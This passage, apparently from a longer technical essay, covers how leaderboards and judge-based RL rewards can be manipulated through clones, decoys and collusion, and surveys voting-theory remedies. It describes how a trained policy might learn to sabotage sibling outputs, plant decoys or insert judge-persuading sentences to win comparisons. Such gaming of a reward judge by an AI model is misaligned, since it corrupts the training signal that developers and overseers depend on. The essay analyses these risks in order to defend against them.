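Sampling the outputs independently gives some protection. If A, B and D are independent draws from one policy, the 2/3 result holds however often the policy writes bad answers, provided the judge is told only that B beat D. The protection can fail when the judge is also given the answers' styles. Suppose the policy sometimes damages informal answers but never formal ones. If an informal answer beats a damaged one, this may show only that the winner is undamaged, which is true of every formal answer. A judge that assumes both styles come from the same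 population would favour the informal answer too much.

### Relative pay and sabotage

Firms face a similar problem when they pay workers for doing better than their colleagues. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed such contests in 1981, and Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that comparing workers is useful when the same outside conditions affect their results. If bad weather cuts every salesperson's sales, comparing them removes that effect, but if their luck is unrelated, comparison only adds other people's luck to each person's measurement.

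Outputs for the same prompt share conditions too, since a hard prompt lowers all their scores. Suppose differences between prompts add a variance of 4 to the scores, and independent errors for each output add a variance of 1. A raw score then has a noise variance of 5. Subtracting the score of another output for the same prompt reduces this to 2, and subtracting the average score of seven others reduces it to about 1.14.

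The judge can score each output alone, without reading its siblings, and the developer can then subtract the average score. Separate scoring can't remove changes in the judge's standards from one call to the next, which reading the outputs side by side can partly cancel.

Relative pay also rewards workers for making their colleagues do worse. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that smaller pay differences reduce this behaviour, so some pay compression is efficient. Workers also put in less effort when the reward for winning is smaller, so the firm gives up some effort in exchange for more cooperation.

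This remedy carries over poorly to training. Suppose a developer compresses the rewards for a winning and a losing output from 1 and 0 to 0.6 and 0.4. If training divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO often does, the advantages are +1 and −1 both before and after compression. Without that division, compression shrinks the reward for better answers and the reward for lowering a sibling's score by the same proportion, so it makes the policy change less without steering it away from sabotage.

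Outputs can sabotage one another, but in fewer ways than employees can. Independently sampled siblings can't interfere with one another's work, so an output can hurt a sibling only through what the judge reads. Paying a whole team equally removes the incentive to sabotage a colleague, and set-level credit does the same for siblings. But if the set's reward is its best score, set-level credit also rewards decoys.

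Outside references avoid both problems and keep much of the benefit of comparison. For each prompt, the developer can have the judge compare each of the policy's outputs with the same reference answer, written by another model of similar ability. An unusually strong reference lowers all the outputs' scores, but subtracting the group mean removes much of that shared effect. The policy can't weaken the reference or place a decoy beside its best answer, though it can still learn what persuades the judge in a side-by-side comparison.

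## How can a ranking be made robust to added entries?

A developer can protect its own training by choosing outside references. The organiser of a public leaderboard has no control over what developers enter, so it can only change how it turns votes into scores. Most proposed remedies address either the extra chance at a high score that a developer gets by entering a clone or the ranking reversals caused by disagreement among voters, but not both.

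### Asking developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues use a method called You-Rank-We-Rank to address the extra chance at a high score that a developer gets by entering another model. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The platform fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes as usual, then gives each model the lowest fitted score among that model and those its developer ranked above it.

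Suppose a developer enters two copies of one model, and luck gives one copy 1210 points and the other 1190. On an ordinary leaderboard, the developer's best score is 1210. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, its highest corrected score is always the score of the model it put first, however many copies it enters. If it put the 1190 copy first, the other copy drops to 1190 as well. The developer can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, so its best score averages 1200, the same as with a single copy.

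The conference ICML has tried a related method, in which authors rank their own papers. It in effect averages the scores that contradict an author's ranking. Averaging would leave part of the incentive to enter clones. In the example, the best copy would get 1210 half the time and 1200 the other half, so the clone would still add five points on average.

You-Rank-We-Rank doesn't require the platform to know which models are clones. This is useful because the platform often has no access to a model's internals, and a developer could alter a copy slightly to escape detection.

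Hays and colleagues prove that, whatever rankings the developers submit, a developer can gain little compared with entering each distinct model once. The gain is the increase in the developer's chance of coming first on the leaderboards it cares about. They describe the maximum gain as of order 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models, so quadrupling the votes would halve the limit. Their formal theorem also requires a large number of models, because a clone is still a new competitor for everyone else.

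In simulations based on Arena's scores, clones gained nothing on average under this method, even on the leaderboards with the fewest votes. Some models still gained up to about two places because the clone changed the competition. When developers ranked their own models correctly, the final ranking was also closer to the true one, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models.

### When developers rank their models wrongly

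A developer that ranks its weaker model first lowers the score of its better one. If the true scores are 1300 and 1200 and the developer reverses the order, both models end up at 1200, and collecting more votes doesn't correct the error.

Hays and colleagues simulated such mistakes by adding noise to the developers' knowledge of their models. You-Rank-We-Rank remained more accurate than the ordinary ranking until the number of pairs in the wrong order was about equal to the number of models. A leaderboard with 300 models has nearly 45,000 pairs, so the advantage disappears when fewer than 1% of them are in the wrong order. Developers would therefore need to know quite precisely how their models compare. They could learn this from private testing, provided that the platform ignores the test votes when it ranks the released models.

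Another version applies the correction only when the two models' confidence intervals overlap, so enough votes can override a developer's mistake. This makes the guarantee against clones slightly weaker, because the intervals are sometimes wrong.

Developers may also misrank on purpose. Suppose a developer has a closed model with no chance of winning any leaderboard, and an open-weight model that is almost as good and could win the open-weight leaderboard. If the developer honestly ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low score for that model also lowers the open model's score. With independent errors of 10 points in each score, the open model would lose between five and six points on average. The developer can avoid this loss by ranking the open model first.

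Hays and colleagues show that correcting scores separately within each leaderboard removes this motive. A developer that enters one copy of each model then does best by ranking them honestly, however few votes there are. The drawback is that two models may appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards.

A harder problem is that real leaderboards accept entries over time. A developer could enter a copy, see its score, enter another copy ranked above it, and repeat this until one gets a high score by luck. Earlier copies don't limit the score of a new copy ranked above them, so the developer again gets extra chances at a high score. The organiser could require new entries to rank below old ones, but then a better successor could never score higher than the model it replaces.

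You-Rank-We-Rank also does not prevent reversals caused by disagreement among voters. In the earlier Borda example, 45 voters ranked the models A, C, B and 55 ranked them B, A, C. If A's developer had entered C and honestly ranked it below A, the correction would not have changed A's score, and A would still have overtaken B. The proof excludes this case by assuming that all votes follow one set of Bradley–Terry strengths.

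### Giving less weight to wins by weaker models

Fleisig and colleagues propose a remedy for such reversals, borrowed from elections in Nauru. Under Nauru's version of the Borda count, a first place is worth one point, a second place half a point and a third place a third of a point. Lower places therefore differ little in value, so adding candidates to push a rival down the list is less effective. Political scientists have found such strategic nomination much less effective in Nauru than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count.

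Arena's voters compare two models at a time and don't rank them all, so Fleisig and colleagues first build a ranking from the number of opponents that each model beats head to head. A model in place r gets the weight

1 − β + β/r

where β sets the strength of the adjustment, from 0 for none to 1 for the full harmonic version. They multiply each model's wins by its weight and fit the Bradley–Terry model again. The table shows how this changes the gains in their test with up to ten added copies. The last column converts the rank correlations that they report into pairs of models.

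| β | Largest gain | Average gain | Pairs ordered differently from the usual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | about 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | about 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | about 40 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raised the average gain. An organiser might reasonably choose 0.5 instead, since it lowered both gains and moved only half as many pairs. But these results come from one dataset, and stronger weighting doesn't always give more protection, as the last row shows. The method has no proven limit on what an attacker can gain.

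The weighting makes strategic nomination harder but does not rule it out, as an example with models A, B and C shows. B beats both others, so its wins count in full. A comes second and C last, and with β = 0.75, A's wins count for 0.625 each and C's for 0.5. The fit then puts B 23 Elo points ahead of A, whereas the ordinary fit put it 92 points behind. But a second copy of C puts A back in front, and with β = 0.5, a single copy is still enough.

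### Sharing one weight among near copies

Another approach counts similar candidates as less than one candidate each. Procaccia and colleagues develop it for reward models, where the candidates are answers rather than whole systems. A standard reward model counts an opponent twice if it has a copy, and they prove that this can change the rewards substantially no matter how close the copy is to the original.

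One method places each answer at a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. It weights each answer by the share of the space that lies closer to that answer than to any other in the data. When the method fits the rewards, each comparison between two answers counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

In one of their illustrations, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners. The table shows how adding a near copy of the answer at (1, 1) affects the weights.

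| Position of the answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near copy | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes almost all its weight from the answer it resembles. Together the two have a weight of 0.42 instead of 0.375, and the increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

The weights also correct the ranking in the earlier cycle example, where adding a clone of B put A above C. If B and its clone share the weight that B had alone, the average win rates of A, B and C all return to 50%.

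Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any chosen tolerance, adding a copy close enough to the original answer changes no reward by more than that tolerance. The theorem doesn't specify how close the copy must be. It assumes that the data reflect the true win rate for every pair of answers and that people value similar answers almost equally.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers and to play three types of annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted method, the average rewards hardly changed. The test covers one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Real preference data also rarely include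 enough comparisons of every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar answers before fitting, which makes the result depend on how the developer forms the groups.

The method depends on how distance is measured, because a paraphrase that the measure places far from the original gets a full weight of its own. The method can also give a lot of weight to an odd answer that has no neighbours, so an entrant who can no longer gain by submitting copies could try submitting an odd answer instead. For example, if three answers sit within a tenth of a unit of each other in one corner of the square and a fourth sits alone in the opposite corner, the fourth gets 43% of the weight.

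The assumption that people value similar answers almost equally also rules out the most dangerous kind of copy. An answer missing only its final step may be worded almost exactly like the original, yet every reader may prefer the original. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, C is such a copy of A. If A and C each get a quarter of the weight and B gets half, A's weighted average win rate is 60% and B's is 52.5%, so A still overtakes B.

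### Independence of clones

Voting theorists define clones by how voters rank them, so they don't need a measure of distance. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Oregon's 1934 election for governor. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, although two Republicans together had more than 182,000. One of the Republicans had lost the party's primary and was running as an independent.

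Candidates are clones if no voter ranks another candidate between any two of them. A voting rule satisfies independence of clones if removing one clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or whether any particular non-clone wins. In the example with 45 and 55 voters, A and C are clones because no voter ranks B between them. Removing C changes the Borda winner from A to B, so the Borda count violates independence of clones.

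This condition protects outsiders, but it allows an added clone to change which member of the group wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| 2 | a₂ | a₁ | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a₂ | a₁ |
| 3 | c | a₂ | a₁ | b |

The candidates a₁ and a₂ are clones. Under plurality voting, b wins with four first places, but if a₂ withdraws, a₁ wins with five, so plurality voting isn't independent of clones. Single transferable vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Here it eliminates a₂, then c, then b, and elects a₁, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. It also elects a₁ if a₂ withdraws.

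Composition consistency is a stronger condition than independence of clones, and it rules this out. It requires a rule to give the same result as a two-stage procedure, which first applies the rule with each group of clones treated as one candidate, then applies it again within the winning group. In the example, the group of a₁ and a₂ wins the first stage, and a₂ wins the second by nine votes to three. Single transferable vote therefore fails the condition.

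Under independence of clones, a developer who adds another model to a family of similar ones can't change whether the winner comes from that family. Under composition consistency, the addition also can't make a worse member of the family the winner.

Berker and colleagues examined a range of rules known for resisting clones and found only two that pass the stronger test. One relies on a chosen voter to break ties, so it doesn't treat all voters equally. The other names a single winner only if some candidate beats every other head to head. The researchers also give an efficient way to convert any rule that treats candidates alike into a composition-consistent one, by working through the groups of clones from the largest to the smallest. The conversion keeps some good properties of the original rule but can lose others. For example, a candidate could lose because a voter ranked it higher, if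 the change broke up a group of clones.

These results concern rules that choose winners, while a leaderboard publishes a whole ranking. Berker and colleagues prove that no ranking rule that treats all voters equally can be composition-consistent. The definition of clones is also strict, because two models are no longer clones if even one voter ranks a third model between them. With thousands of voters, even two copies of the same model would probably not qualify, because their answers vary between prompts.

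### Maximal lotteries

A rule can also respond to disagreement by choosing at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proposes this for training language models. For each pair of options i and j, let M_ij be the number of voters who prefer i to j minus the number who prefer j to i. A lottery p gives each option a probability. It is a maximal lottery if

Σ_i Σ_j p_i M_ij q_j ≥ 0

for every other lottery q. This means that no other lottery would beat it in an average head-to-head vote. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. If three options form an even cycle, each gets a third.

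The paper tests the idea with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, that names a favourite colour. In the simulated population, 40% rank the colours red, green, blue and 60% rank them blue, red, green. The model trained with standard RLHF chose blue, the majority's favourite, but switched to red when the researchers added green. This is the same Borda reversal as before, with green in the role of C. The model trained towards a maximal lottery answered blue almost every time, with or without green.

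The training method for the lottery rewards each answer with its average win rate against its siblings, as in the earlier image experiment. But here the win rates came from a table of the population's preferences, so no answer could influence how a judge read its siblings. The model had only three colours to choose from, and the researchers made sure all three kept appearing during training. The experiment illustrates the rule well but gives little evidence about how well the method would work on free text with a language model as judge.

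The paper describes maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives, but in a different sense from the condition on choice probabilities defined at the start. Here it means that the group's preference between two lotteries depends only on what voters think of the options in those lotteries. Adding a third option can still change how often the rule selects red or blue, even though it can't change whether the group prefers red to blue.

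Suppose B beats A by 60 votes to 40. The maximal lottery always selects B. A's developer now enters C, which beats B and loses to A, both by 60 to 40. The three models form a cycle, so the lottery selects each with probability one third. A's probability has risen from zero, and its developer, who owns both A and C, wins two thirds of the time. The odds of B over A have also changed, so the rule violates the condition on choice probabilities. Part of this gain is fair, because C beats B, but A hasn't improved and still loses to B.

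Weak entries can't have this effect. If a new entry would lose to or tie with a random draw from the existing lottery, that lottery remains maximal. Decoys and inferior copies therefore can't change the result just by adding easy wins. Maximal lotteries are also composition-consistent, so if someone adds a clone of B to the cycle, B and its clone share B's one-third probability, and A and C keep theirs.

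A maximal lottery would make an uninformative leaderboard. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the probability, so the leaderboard doesn't distinguish the second-best model from the worst.

### Ratings that ignore copies

A maximal lottery is also the solution of a game in which two players each pick an option and the player whose option gets more votes wins. In an equilibrium of such a game, no player would gain by switching choices. Adding a copy of an existing option gives nobody a new way to gain, so ratings based on such games can ignore clones.

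Earlier clone-invariant ratings worked only for games between two players with strictly opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends them to any number of players and to games in which interests partly coincide. The ratings can cover prompts and tasks as well as models. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared plan selects every player's option at random and no player would do better by committing in advance to a single option. Marris and colleagues tried the ratings on language models, among other things.

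The guarantee covers exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests inexact ones by adding up to 1,000 nearly redundant prompts chosen to distort the results. Elo ratings became increasingly skewed, while the rankings based on equilibria changed only gradually. However, this experiment used repeated prompts, and a developer who adds near copies of a model might find a different weakness. According to the paper, the language model that judged the answers may also favour Google's Gemini models, so the paper's rankings of particular models are less reliable than its comparison of ranking methods.

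### Limits that no rule avoids

Some of the remaining weakness is unavoidable. Berker and colleagues describe a 2001 theorem by Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, in which candidates have preferences about who wins. A voting rule is candidate-stable if no candidate can ever get a result it prefers by withdrawing while all the others run. The theorem is that no rule can be candidate-stable if it elects any candidate whom all voters rank first and doesn't simply follow one dictator.

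The theorem allows candidates to have almost any preferences about one another. Berker and colleagues make the narrower assumption that each candidate would rather see its own clones win than an outsider. They show that running is then always at least as good as withdrawing under any rule that is independent of clones. A company with several nearly identical models roughly fits this assumption. A company whose models appeal to different voters doesn't fit it, because those models aren't clones, and the company might gain by withdrawing one.

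Benchmarks with many tasks face a related limit. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt show that adding irrelevant models can change the overall order when a benchmark ranks models on each task and combines the ranks. Zhang and Hardt describe a trade-off between diversity and stability. The earlier example with correctness and brevity shows why it arises, since the decoy could reverse the order of the target and the rival only because each was better on one attribute. If one model ranks above another on every task, no added model can reverse their order, but tasks that always rank models the same way add little information to one another.

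Averaging the models' raw scores instead of their ranks would prevent this kind of reversal, since the gap between two models' averages doesn't depend on a third model. But a task with widely spread scores would then dominate the average. If the organiser corrects for that by rescaling each task's scores to the range the entered models span, added models can affect the result again.

### Fixed matches in small tournaments

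Best-of-n selection often uses a knockout or a round robin instead of a fitted score. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg's *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) proves an exact limit on how well such tournament rules can resist collusion if they always choose a candidate who beats everyone else, when there is one.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Under any rule, the three probabilities of winning add up to 1, so at least one pair of candidates has a combined probability of no more than two thirds. Suppose that pair is A and C. If C deliberately loses to A, A has beaten both opponents and the rule must choose it. The pair's combined probability rises to 1, a gain of at least a third. The other two pairs can do the same by reversing the match between them.

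So no rule of this kind can limit a pair's gain to less than a third. According to *How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (2026), several simple rules achieve this limit, including a knockout with a random draw. In the cycle, whichever candidate skips the first round wins the knockout, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning.

Larger groups can gain more. Schneider and his co-authors show that every such rule allows a group of k colluding candidates to gain at least (k − 1)/(2k − 1), which is 40% for three candidates and approaches 50% as the group grows. According to *Toward Fair and Strategyproof Tournament Rules for Tournaments with Partially Transferable Utilities* (2024), the best rule found for groups of three limits their gain to 50%, so a better rule may exist.

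An athlete can lose one match on purpose and try hard in the next, but a draft has the same text in every comparison. To lose only to a particular opponent, it would need wording that makes the judge prefer that opponent without weakening the draft against others, such as a sentence that defers to any answer containing a certain phrase. A policy might learn to write such sentences if it wrote both drafts and training rewarded them jointly, but removing self-assessments from drafts before the judge sees them would eliminate most of the opportunity.

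Collusion also helps only when there is an outside draft to beat, so the limit of a third matters only when drafts from several developers compete. Even then, a developer who can't fix a match may be able to enter a new draft that beats the rival's draft and loses to the developer's favourite, as A's developer did with C in the lottery. This doesn't require throwing a match, so a rule designed to resist collusion doesn't prevent it.
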